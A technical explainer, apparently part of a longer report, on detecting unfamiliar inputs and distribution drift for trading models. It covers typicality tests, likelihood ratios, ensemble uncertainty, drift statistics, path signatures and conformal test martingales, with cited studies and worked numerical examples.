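KL(Q‖P) measures how different Q is from P and is never negative. The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. In the quiet market, KL is 31.8 and the entropy is 69.3 lower than before, which gives 31.8 − 69.3 = −37.5. The new data gets the higher likelihood because the fall in entropy is larger than KL. Both are proportional to the number of features here, so adding more features of the same kind makes the problem worse.

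### Testing for typical scores

If unusually low scores are as suspicious as unusually high ones, the alarm should check both. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for a batch of M inputs. It raises an alarm when

|average score of the batch − average score of the training data| > ε

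To set ε, they repeatedly drew batches of M inputs from held-out data, computed the same difference for each batch, and chose the value that only 1% of these differences exceeded.

In the example with 100 independent features, the test would catch almost every quiet day from that day's data alone. But if correlation makes the 100 features behave like ten independent ones, a two-sided limit that flags 1% of ordinary days catches only about 43% of quiet days, so the test needs a batch of days.

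The image experiments also show that batch size matters. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of batches of familiar images. Larger batches did not always help. A pixel-by-pixel model trained on pictures of clothing assigned printed letters almost the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of letters, even in batches of 25.

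For a daily strategy, a batch of ten means waiting two weeks. The test also treats the inputs in a batch as independent, but volatility clusters, so a limit set from random draws would cause too many false alarms. Setting it from blocks of consecutive days would help. Averaging can also hide unusual days, since five very quiet ones and five very wild ones can cancel out.

Whether a day looks typical also depends on which quantity the developers check, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Suppose 100 independent features, measured in standard deviations from their means, all equal exactly 1. The squared distance from the mean is 100, which is typical. But the average of the features is 1, and on ordinary days that average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so this day's average is ten standard deviations above its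 mean.

Density depends on the scale used for the input. If a model's input is the logarithm of the VIX instead of the VIX, the density at each level is multiplied by that level, so the density at a VIX of 80 relative to that at a VIX of 10 becomes eight times as high. This can change how days are ranked even though the market data are the same. More fundamentally, Li and colleagues argue that the chance that an input comes from a different distribution depends on how common it would be under that distribution as well as on p(x), and a model of the training data contains no information about the other distribution.

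### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the failure to features that are common to many kinds of data and do little to distinguish new data from training data. In pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, the likelihood depended largely on the number of black background pixels. Digits have more black background, so a model trained on clothes gave digits a higher likelihood than clothes.

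Their remedy is to train a second model on the background and subtract:

ratio score = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here a low score signals unfamiliar data. The background model, p₀, has the same design as the first but learns from copies of the training data in which a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, has been replaced. Replacing them destroys the detailed patterns but keeps the broad statistics, so the subtraction leaves mostly the detail.

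| Training data and unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Animals and vehicles, house numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of known bacteria, DNA of bacteria found later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The DNA test is the closest of these to trading, because its unfamiliar data are whatever appeared after a cut-off date, but it is also where the method helped least. Even these results relied on examples of unfamiliar data to tune the background model, although Ren and colleagues report that simulated examples can work instead.

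Subtracting the background does not always help. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio beats the plain likelihood, on average, only if the background model gives unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data. Developers must also decide what counts as background, which is much harder for a market than for a photograph. If the background model for the two oil shares treats them as independent, the ratio score is −3.5 for the day of opposite moves and 2.3 for the day both fall 2%, so it correctly flags the opposite moves as strange. But a day when both fall 8% scores 29, which makes it look more familiar than any ordinary day. The ratio has removed the size of the move, which is the main thing the firm needs to detect in a crash.

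### Do market features behave like pixels?

Most of this evidence comes from images, but trading models usually take a table of features. Kim and colleagues tested plain likelihood on 47 tabular datasets and found that it worked well. A simple flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. It did worse than guessing on only one dataset, where most of the other methods did too. It also beat the typicality test overall. In one comparison, a more elaborate flow did worse than the simple one.

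Kim and colleagues give two reasons. Most of these tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The features are also less correlated than neighbouring pixels. To measure this, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the data vary and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was 2% or less for the image datasets and much higher for most tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the two best methods, 82% had a ratio below 50%.

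Market features probably fall in between. A dozen versions of momentum and volatility may vary in only three or four directions, which gives a low ratio by tabular standards. The benchmark also takes its normal test records from the same collection as its training records, whereas normal market conditions change over time. A firm with a few dozen features can reasonably start with a plain likelihood score, but it should set an alarm for very low scores as well as high ones, because the quiet-market problem can also occur in data other than images.

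### Splitting uncertainty in two

Density scores don't depend on the trading model. Another approach measures the uncertainty in the trading model's own forecasts, usually with an ensemble. Developers train the same network several times, with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order. The networks make similar forecasts where training data is plentiful, because they all had to fit the same examples. Where data is sparse, their forecasts depend more on the random starting weights and tend to spread out.

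If each network i outputs an expected return μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the variance of the ensemble's forecast splits into two parts:

total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The average of σᵢ² is the aleatoric uncertainty, the market noise that the networks predict. The variance of the μᵢ is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the networks' mean forecasts differ. The table shows five networks' forecasts of the next day's return, in per cent, on three hypothetical days.

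| Day | Five forecasts | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and familiar | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 1 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |
| Volatile and familiar | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 9 | 0.0002 | 9.00 |
| Volatile and unfamiliar | −0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 9 | 0.532 | 9.53 |

The average forecast is 0.10 on both volatile days, and the total variance differs by only 6%, so a system that monitors only the total would treat the two days almost identically. The epistemic part of the variance is more than 2,000 times larger on the unfamiliar day. Its square root that day is 0.73, seven times the average forecast, so the ensemble gives no clear signal to buy or sell. A system that sizes positions by uncertainty can use the epistemic part separately.

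For a model that predicts only "up" or "down", the same split uses entropy. If two networks both put the chance of a rise at 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network puts it at 99% and the other at 1%, the average is still 50% and the total still one bit, but 0.92 bits of it are epistemic.

Ren and colleagues also tested ensembles, using a different score based on the networks' averaged predictions. On the DNA data, a single classifier detected unfamiliar bacteria with an AUROC of 0.634. Five classifiers raised it to 0.682 and 20 to 0.695. Most of the gain came from the first five, which suggests that a firm may not need to pay to train a large ensemble.

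### Dropout and Bayesian networks

Dropout sampling is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one network. A standard way to prevent overfitting is to switch off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The software normally switches all the units back on to make forecasts. In dropout sampling, it keeps switching units off at random, runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times, and treats the spread of the forecasts as epistemic uncertainty.

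This spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the developers choose. Suppose a model forecasts 0.1 times x, and the software sets the coefficient to zero 10% of the time and scales it up the rest of the time to keep the average forecast the same. At x = 10, the variance of the forecasts is 0.11 whether the developers estimated the coefficient from 100 days of data or 100,000, although more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

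In theory, a Bayesian neural network accounts properly for the model's own uncertainty. It starts with a prior distribution over its weights, updates it with the training data, and averages its forecasts over all the weights that remain plausible. Exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so developers use approximations, and many researchers regard ensembles as one of the better ones.

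The epistemic variance of a forecast is easy to calculate for a linear model with one coefficient. With seven years of daily data (1,764 days), daily noise of 1% and a feature x with a standard deviation of 1, it is x²/1,764 in squared percentage points. That is about 0.0006 at x = 1 and 0.06 at x = 10, so uncertainty grows away from the data, as it should. But the formula covers only uncertainty about the slope of the line. It is valid at x = 10 only if the relation is still a straight line there, and the training data may not include a single day that far out.

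### Predicting the error directly

A firm can also train a second model to predict the size of the trading model's errors from the same inputs. The developers fit the trading model on one period, record its errors on the next, and repeat this as they move forward through the data. They then fit the second model to those errors. The errors must come from days the trading model was not fitted on, because its errors on its own training data understate its errors on new data.

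The error model predicts forecast errors, which are what the firm cares about, and it can find conditions that are common in the training data but still produce bad forecasts. For example, it can learn that a model forecasts badly on days when central banks announce interest rates. No distance score would flag those days, because the training data contains many of them.

However, noise in daily returns makes it hard for an error model to learn when forecasts are wrong. The expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true expected return. With daily noise of 1%, a gap of 0.1 percentage points, enough to wipe out most daily signals, raises the expected squared error only from 1.00 to 1.01. Even with normally distributed returns, distinguishing those two figures at two standard errors would take about 80,000 days of data. An error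 model trained on daily returns will therefore learn mainly to predict volatility, which simpler tools already predict well.

The error model has the same gaps in its training data as the trading model. Both were trained on data from 2013 to 2019, so when the VIX reaches 82, the predicted error is as much an extrapolation as the forecast.

### The wrong-questions objection

Li and colleagues reject detecting unfamiliar inputs with a model trained for another task. Scores based on such a model's internal features measure whether an input produces an unusual internal state, and scores based on its outputs measure whether the model is unsure which answer to give. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

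In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance between features therefore detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

One experiment tested how much any feature-based score could achieve by training a simple classifier on a network's features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from the largest network tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult set of images. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image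 made detection worse for others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

Scores based on outputs also did poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models and set each alarm to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the alarms also accepted about two-thirds of unfamiliar images, because the models were confident about them. At the same setting, the alarm for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from an unfamiliar set based on image captions. The image models were also often unsure about familiar photographs that contained several objects.

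Some of the usual remedies had drawbacks. Training a network to be unsure about a set of outlier images improved detection in most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that were only mildly different from the training data. The equivalent in trading would be a model that does worse in slightly unusual markets it could have handled. Adding a separate category for "anything else" worked only when the new images resembled the outliers used in training. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Similarly, a trading model trained with 2008 as its example of a crisis might not recognise a different kind of crisis.

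Epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem either, because it shrinks everywhere as a Bayesian model gets more training data and becomes more certain of its weights. In the linear example, doubling the number of days halves the uncertainty at x = 10, even if none of the new days is near 10. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer to a network's features and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images with more data.

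### Whether a trader should care about novelty

The experiments mostly use images from new categories, so none of the answers the model can give is correct. A trading model's forecast always has a correct answer, which is the return that follows, and the forecast may be good even when the inputs are unfamiliar. If the relation between inputs and returns hasn't changed, an alarm about unfamiliar inputs is a false alarm. A trader could therefore argue that the score only has to predict errors, whether or not it detects new data.

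This reply answers about half of the objection. The photographs with several objects count against uncertainty as a test of novelty, but a trader would be happy to skip a familiar day when the model's predictions are very uncertain. The reply doesn't resolve the problem of confident mistakes on unfamiliar images, because low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input that the model gets wrong is misleading whether the aim is to detect novelty or error.

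In an ensemble of decision trees fitted on data from 2013 to 2019, each tree's forecast stays the same however far the VIX rises above its training range. The spread between the trees' forecasts therefore stays the same too, and so does the ensemble's measured uncertainty.

The second consists of five linear models with coefficients of 0.098, 0.099, 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 on a feature with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 8, far outside the training data, their forecasts lie between 0.78% and 0.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.011 percentage points. Suppose the relation reverses for extreme values, as it might when investors are forced to sell, and the true expected return is −0.8%. The average forecast is then wrong by 1.6 points, about 140 times the standard deviation of the forecasts. The forecasts are close together because all five models are linear, and training more copies would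 not reveal that the true relation isn't.

The members of a neural network ensemble can disagree more, but they still share the same design, inputs and training history. Wide disagreement is therefore good evidence that a forecast is unreliable, but close agreement is reassuring only when the inputs are near the training data. A firm that uses an ensemble should also measure the raw inputs' distance from the training data or their density under it, and should not let a low spread among the forecasts override an alarm from that measure.

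## Testing a stream of market data for drift

Detecting the drift of 2022, when no single VIX close stood out, would have required comparing whole samples rather than scoring one day at a time. A monitor keeps a reference sample, usually the training data, and a window of recent live data, such as the last 60 trading days. Each day it adds the newest observation to the window, drops the oldest and measures how much the two samples differ.

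A short window gives noisy results, but a long one reacts slowly. Twenty days after a sudden change, two-thirds of the data in a 60-day window still predates the change.

### Four measures of difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares cumulative distributions. Let F(x) be the share of training days with a return of x or less, and G(x) the same share in the live window. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

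D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

With 1,764 training days and 60 live days, all independent, D exceeds about 0.21 only 1% of the time if nothing has changed.

The population stability index (PSI), which Solozobov used on consumer loans, sorts the data into bins, usually ten that each hold a tenth of the training data. If pᵢ is bin i's share of the training data and qᵢ is its share of the live data, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

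By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a large one.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance by which the training values would have to move to match the live distribution. For a single feature, it equals the area between F and G and has the same units as the data.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. In practice, developers choose a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is often 1 for identical observations and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

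MMD² = average k within the training data + average k within the live data − 2 × average k between the two

If both samples come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and cancel out.

The table shows how each measure responds to three changes, starting from normally distributed daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%. The figures leave out sampling noise, and the MMD kernel is a bell curve with a width of 1%.

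| Change | KS | PSI | Wasserstein-1 | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility doubles | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.80 points | 0.094 |
| One day in 100 becomes a 20% fall | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 points | 0.0002 |
| Same returns in a different order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The KS statistic responds weakly to changes in volatility. If volatility doubles, the gap between the distributions is only 0.16. The limit for a 60-day window is 0.21 at the 1% significance level, so the test can easily miss the change. Running the test on the absolute value of each return doubles the gap to 0.32.

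Rare crashes barely change KS or PSI. PSI puts a 1.5% fall and a 20% fall in the same bin. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, depends on how far the values moved, which makes it noisy when returns have fat tails. A single 20% fall in a 60-day window adds about 0.33 percentage points to it.

MMD depends heavily on the kernel's width. Widening the kernel from 1% to 10% reduces MMD² for a doubling of volatility from 0.094 to 0.0006. With 60 live days, sampling noise adds about 0.011 to the usual estimate for the narrow kernel and 0.0006 for the wide one. The change is therefore obvious with the narrow kernel but indistinguishable from noise with the wide one, which mostly compares averages.

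KS and PSI usually compare one feature at a time, so they would miss the day two oil shares stopped moving together. MMD can compare all the features at once. The Wasserstein distance can too in principle, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

### Comparing whole price paths

When applied to daily returns, none of the four measures depends on the order of the days. A market that trends and one that reverses every day can have the same daily returns in a different order, but a momentum strategy would profit in the first and lose in the second. The path signature describes a price series in a way that preserves the order.

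Bilokon, Jacquier and McIndoe (2021), in *Market Regime Classification with Signatures*, define a path's signature as a list of integrals along the path. The first level contains the total change in each coordinate. The second contains an integral for each pair of coordinates, the third for each triple, and so on. The signature of a price alone contains only its total change, so they add time as a second coordinate.

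Suppose one share gains a point on each of two days and then loses a point on each of the next two, while another alternates between gaining and losing a point over the same four days. Both end where they started. One of the signature's second-level terms is the area under the price path, measured from the starting price. This area is 4 for the trending share and 2 for the alternating one, so their signatures differ even though their sets of returns are the same.

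Horvath and Issa (2023), in *Non-parametric Online Market Regime Detection and Regime Clustering*, combine signatures with MMD. Their kernel multiplies the matching terms of two signatures and adds up the products. The list of terms is infinite, but the sum for two paths x and y is the final value of a function f that solves

f(s, t) = 1 + ∫₀ˢ ∫₀ᵗ f(u, v) dx(u)·dy(v)

A computer can solve this numerically without cutting the list short. For a suitably bounded set of paths, the average signature determines the paths' distribution, much as the averages of a random number's powers can determine its distribution.

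The detector cuts the price history into short segments of, for example, eight observations each, and groups consecutive segments. It then computes the MMD between the latest group and a reference set of paths. It raises an alarm when this MMD is higher than 95% of the values obtained by comparing random groups within the reference set.

In one test, Horvath and Issa simulated five assets whose volatility switched between 20% and 30% a year at random times. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with accuracy measured segment by segment.

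| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with the full signature | 93.6% | 0.992 | 3.9 s |
| MMD with the first five levels | 72.7% | 0.875 | 5.1 s |
| An earlier signature method | 82.2% | 0.835 | 45.0 s |

They also built a version that accounts for how each path's future depends on its past. When the market switched between a simple random walk and a model whose volatility has a long memory, this version raised accuracy from 77.9% to 83.3%, but a run took 81 seconds instead of one.

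These tests were easy in some ways. The reference paths came from the exact model that generated the normal periods, and Horvath and Issa acknowledge that simpler tools could solve their basic volatility example.

One test on real data used daily closing prices of six large US companies and the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2021. There was no fixed reference set, so the detector compared each group of segments with earlier groups. Its score peaked in the late 1980s and during the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, and it followed the VIX with a lag. On hourly prices of six cryptocurrencies, the detector flagged periods in 2019, late 2020 into 2021, and mid-2022. It did not flag the continuing volatility during 2021, because the preceding months had been similar.

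This is weak evidence for using the method as an alarm. The results are charts, with no count of false alarms. The signal resembles the VIX, which a firm could use directly. A group of eight 8-day segments also spans about three months, so a new regime takes weeks to make up most of the group. The strongest argument for signatures is that they can detect changes in the order of returns, but only the simulations test this.

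### Simulated shocks with known dates

It is hard to grade a detector on real data because nobody knows exactly when each shift began. *DSLOB* (Cao, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by simulating an order book. The simulated market contained random traders, trend followers, market makers, and traders who compared the price with a noisy estimate of the asset's true value. At a random moment, a shock moved that estimate up or down, and the traders who relied on it became more active for a while. Every snapshot of the order book is therefore labeled as coming before or after the shock.

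Cao and colleagues trained three forecasting models on data without shocks and measured their typical error.

| Model | No shock | Small shock | Large shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB, designed for order books | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Transformer, a general-purpose network | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| AdaRNN, designed for shifting data | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The model that was best in normal conditions was worst after a large shock. AdaRNN's error hardly changed, but AdaRNN was the least accurate model before the shock, so its error may have been stable partly because it had learned little. The experiment did not test drift detectors, but the labels could be used to measure how many snapshots a detector needs to detect a shock.

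### Why daily testing causes false alarms

A test at the 1% level has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. Over 252 independent trading days, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵² = 92%

The firm should expect two or three false alarms a year from this one test. If it tests 20 independent features every day, it should expect at least one false alarm on 18% of days, or nearly once a week.

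Tests on a rolling window are not independent, because today's 60-day window shares 59 days with yesterday's. This overlap makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than 92%, but it also means that a false alarm can last for days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A firm that tests daily and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 1% must run each test at a significance level of about 0.004%. The threshold for flagging a shift in an average then rises from 2.6 standard errors to 4.1, so detecting the same shift takes about 2.5 times as much data. The firm must also fix the number of tests in advance, but a live monitor has no planned end.

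Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms on census data with 14 features. For each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when a batch contained 50 people, on 29 days with 100 people and on 12 days with 150. It raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days with 200 people and on none with 300 or more.

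Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and no drift, the average PSI is about 9 × (1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m observations. For a batch of 50, that is 0.18, almost the alarm level. With 1,764 training days and 60 live days, it is 0.16, so a typical day with no drift would count as a moderate change under the customary cut-offs. A strategy that trades once a day would need about ten months of data to fill a batch of 200.

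Singh's results for the other tests are harder to use. He concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but his tables show identical counts with and without it. The KS and MMD tests also averaged fewer than 0.5 false alarms in 30 days, while a single uncorrected test at his 5% level should average 1.5. When he shifted the age feature, KS detected the drift on up to 90% of days, but MMD with its default kernel detected it on almost none, perhaps because shifting one of 14 features has little effect on a distance computed over all of them.

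### When each day resembles the last

Singh drew each batch at random, but successive days in a market are related, most obviously in their volatility. If the correlation between one day's value and the next is ρ, and it fades geometrically at longer gaps, then n days carry about as much information on the average as

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.95, 250 days are worth 250 × 0.05 / 1.95 = 6.4 independent ones.

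A test that treats those 250 days as independent and is meant to raise a false alarm 1% of the time will raise one about two-thirds of the time. Daily returns have little correlation from one day to the next, so a test of the average return is affected much less. Tests of volatility, spreads and other slow-moving features are affected most.

Setting the threshold from blocks of consecutive days, as for the typicality test, works only if each block is long enough for the correlation to fade. That takes about 60 days when ρ is 0.95, so seven years of data would provide only about 30 blocks, too few to estimate a 1% limit well.

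### Betting against the claim that nothing has changed

Sequential tests address the problem of repeated testing. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation before it arrives. The bets are fair if the data has not drifted, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. If the gambler's wealth grows very large, the data has probably drifted.

By Ville's inequality, if the bets are fair and wealth starts at 1 and can never be negative, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. If the chance of getting there were more than 1%, the average final wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts at 1. The limit covers the whole life of the monitor, so the firm can check it every day without correcting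 for repeated testing.

The gambler needs a bet that is fair whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use conformal test martingales, which work as follows:

1. The monitor gives each observation a score, such as its distance from the nearest training point.
2. It computes p, the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, breaking ties at random.
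3. It multiplies wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is a number between −1 and 1 chosen in advance. A positive ε is a bet on high scores.

If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely, then p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It averages 0.5, so the bet is fair. The bet uses only ranks because a gambler who used the full data could not make any useful bet that is fair under every exchangeable distribution (*Betting on Moments*, 2026).

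If every new score ranks at 0.9 and ε is 1, wealth grows by 40% a day and passes 100 on day 14. This type of bet can multiply wealth by at most 1.5 per observation, so wealth that starts at 1 needs at least 12 observations to reach the alarm level of 100. That is too slow for a crash if the strategy trades once a day, but fast enough if the observations are one-minute prices.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines and then switched the data to red. In one experiment, wealth reached about 10⁷⁰. In another, the alarm was set to go off when wealth reached 100. The median delay was 29 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, and between 55 and 156 wines, depending on the model, when the score was the prediction error. The distance score is faster, but it also responds to changes that don't make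 the model's predictions worse.

The gambler tends to lose wealth while nothing changes and must win it back after a shift. A method called CUSUM deals with this by dividing current wealth by its lowest earlier value, but this weakens the guarantee. A false alarm will usually come eventually, though with a threshold of c, the average time until it comes is at least c observations. A threshold of 100 on daily data could therefore mean a false alarm every five months on average. Guaranteeing an average of at least ten years would require a threshold of 2,520.

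### When shifted data joins the reference

A standard conformal monitor adds every new observation to its reference data for ranking, so after a shift the reference fills up with new data, as a rolling window does. Suppose a monitor has 60 reference days and the market shifts so far that every new score is higher than every old one. The first new day ranks near 1. After 60 new days, the next day's rank averages 0.75, and after 540 it averages 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected with no shift.

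Vovk and colleagues saw this in some of their wine experiments, where wealth stopped growing as red wine came to count as normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran such monitors 50 times on a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Even when the shift came some time after the start, only a small fraction of the runs detected it.

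The obvious fix is to rank every observation against the same fixed sample, such as the training data, but a gambler could then grow rich without any drift because the sample never matches the market perfectly. For example, if the sample's median is slightly too low, more than half of all future observations will rank in the upper half, and a gambler who notices this can profit by betting on it.

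*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a frozen sample of 500 scores without proving that the bets stay fair, and reports false alarms in at most 1% of its tests. However, the test streams were drawn at random from the same 500 scores, so the sample matched their distribution exactly and the tests could not produce false alarms caused by a mismatch between the two.

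Shaer and colleagues proposed a repair in 2026 that charges a fee on every bet. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains that the fee is proportional to the size of the bet and to the possible error in the reference sample. With n reference observations, a standard bound limits that error to √(ln 40 / 2n) with 95% probability, which is 0.043 for 1,000 observations and 0.18 for 60. With 60 reference days, the average rank must therefore rise above 0.68 or fall below 0.32 before the gambler can expect to profit.

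Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to avoid the fee. The n reference values divide the number line into n + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, the chance that live observation t falls in a given slot is

(1 + number of earlier live observations in that slot) / (n + t)

Four reference values divide the number line into five slots. If the market hasn't drifted, the first live observation has a 1/5 chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top slot, that slot's chance rises to 2/6 for the next observation. Bets at these odds are exactly fair because the odds account for what the live data shows about errors in the reference sample.

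In nine simulated settings with 1,000 reference observations, Kuang and Xia's method reached an 80% chance of detection with 10% to 23% fewer observations than the older method. The difference was much larger with small reference samples. On corrupted photographs with 30 reference images, their method needed 23 images to detect the change, and the older method needed 3,757.

They also raised the standard deviation by half without moving the average. Monitors that bet on high or low ranks almost never detected this change within 1,000 observations, because the extra high and low values cancelled out, but a monitor that bet on ranks far from the middle almost always did. A firm that ranks raw returns therefore needs this second kind of bet, or it could miss a large rise in volatility.

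They also prove that if such a test uses a fixed reference sample and works without assumptions about the distribution, its chance of detecting a shift is limited, however much live data arrives. For example, suppose the data are normally distributed and their average shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. With 60 reference observations and a false-alarm probability of 1%, the chance of ever detecting the shift is at most 22%.

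Liu and colleagues found that the median delay of the method with the fee was about nine times as long when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations, which is 16 years of daily data but only about ten days of one-minute prices. Their solution divides the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so one who begins just after the shift has lost nothing before it. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods.

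The alarm level of 1/α from Ville's inequality is often stricter than necessary. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) recalibrates it to detect shifts more efficiently.

### Why market data breaks the guarantees

Ville's inequality only requires fair bets, but all of these methods rely on exchangeable data to make the bets fair. Kuang and Xia, and Liu and colleagues, make the slightly stronger assumption that normal observations are independent draws from one distribution. The usual thresholds for KS tests, and MMD thresholds computed by shuffling single days, require similar assumptions.

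Market returns are not exchangeable because volatility clusters. A year with all its turbulent days in March and April is far more likely than one with the same days scattered at random. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the conformal test as a way to detect any failure of exchangeability, so clustering can set it off. If a turbulent spell keeps the rank of each day's return size at about 0.7, a bet with ε = 1 multiplies wealth by 1.2 a day and reaches 100 in 26 days. The alarm would correctly indicate that the data are not exchangeable, but the training data may contain several similar spells.

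A common remedy is to remove the predictable part of the data first. The developers fit a volatility model on the training data and convert each return into a standardized residual:

z = (return − predicted return) / predicted volatility

If the volatility model is right, the residuals are close to independent draws from one distribution, and the monitor can test those instead. For example, a GARCH model might predict tomorrow's variance as 0.02 + 0.10 × (today's return)² + 0.88 × today's predicted variance, with returns in per cent. After a 3% fall on a day with a predicted volatility of 1%, the model predicts a volatility of 1.34% for the next day. A 2.7% fall that day has a residual of about −2, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

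The guarantee becomes approximate because the developers have to estimate the volatility model, and their estimate is never exactly right. Standardizing also removes information the firm may need about the level of volatility. Volatility could rise far beyond anything in the training data while the residuals stay ordinary, so a separate monitor should track it.

The same approach works for slow-moving features. The developers predict each day's value from the previous day's and test the prediction errors, which prevents false alarms. But when successive days have a correlation of 0.95, a one-standard-deviation shift in the feature's long-run average moves the average error by only 0.16 of the errors' standard deviation. A simple test at the 1% level would need about a year of data to detect that shift, because such highly correlated data contain little information about the long-run average.

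As with a distance score, the firm can also set the threshold using past data that it held back from training. This doesn't require exchangeable data, and it shows how the monitor handles real clusters of volatility. But the false-alarm rate is only an estimate from a few years of history, which may include just one or two turbulent periods.

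## Whether an alarm predicts losses, and where to set the threshold

A drift test can correctly detect that market data have changed while the trading model keeps making money. A shift counts as harmful if it worsens the model's results by more than a tolerance the firm has chosen. Before acting on alarms, the firm needs evidence that they precede losses, and must work out how likely failure has to be to make stopping worthwhile.

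### Large shifts that did no harm

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether the size of a shift predicts the damage. They ran two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on road-sensor data from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego, without training them further. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in another location, which gave nine shifts in total. The table shows the three San Diego shifts.

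| Shift in San Diego | Wasserstein-1 distance (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday to weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Sensors in another location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Rush hour to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest shift raised errors the most. Across all three datasets, both models' errors fell in seven of the nine shifts, or six under other groupings of the San Diego sensors. The other harmful shift was to a new group of sensors in Los Angeles, where errors rose by about 20% at a middling distance. The rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, which could easily be chance with only nine shifts (p = 0.20), but the results show no sign that larger shifts do more damage. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the difference in averages were no better at predicting the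 change in error.

This is partly because some conditions are easier to forecast. Off-peak traffic is lighter, so errors measured in vehicles are smaller. When Bishi and colleagues compared each model with a simple historical average, the correlation was very close to zero, and San Diego weekends still had the largest loss of skill. The choice of error measure can even reverse a result. Chronos-2's error on off-peak traffic in San Diego fell by a third in vehicles but rose by 63% as a percentage of the traffic. A trading firm must similarly choose whether to measure forecast error, profit, or profit relative to volatility.

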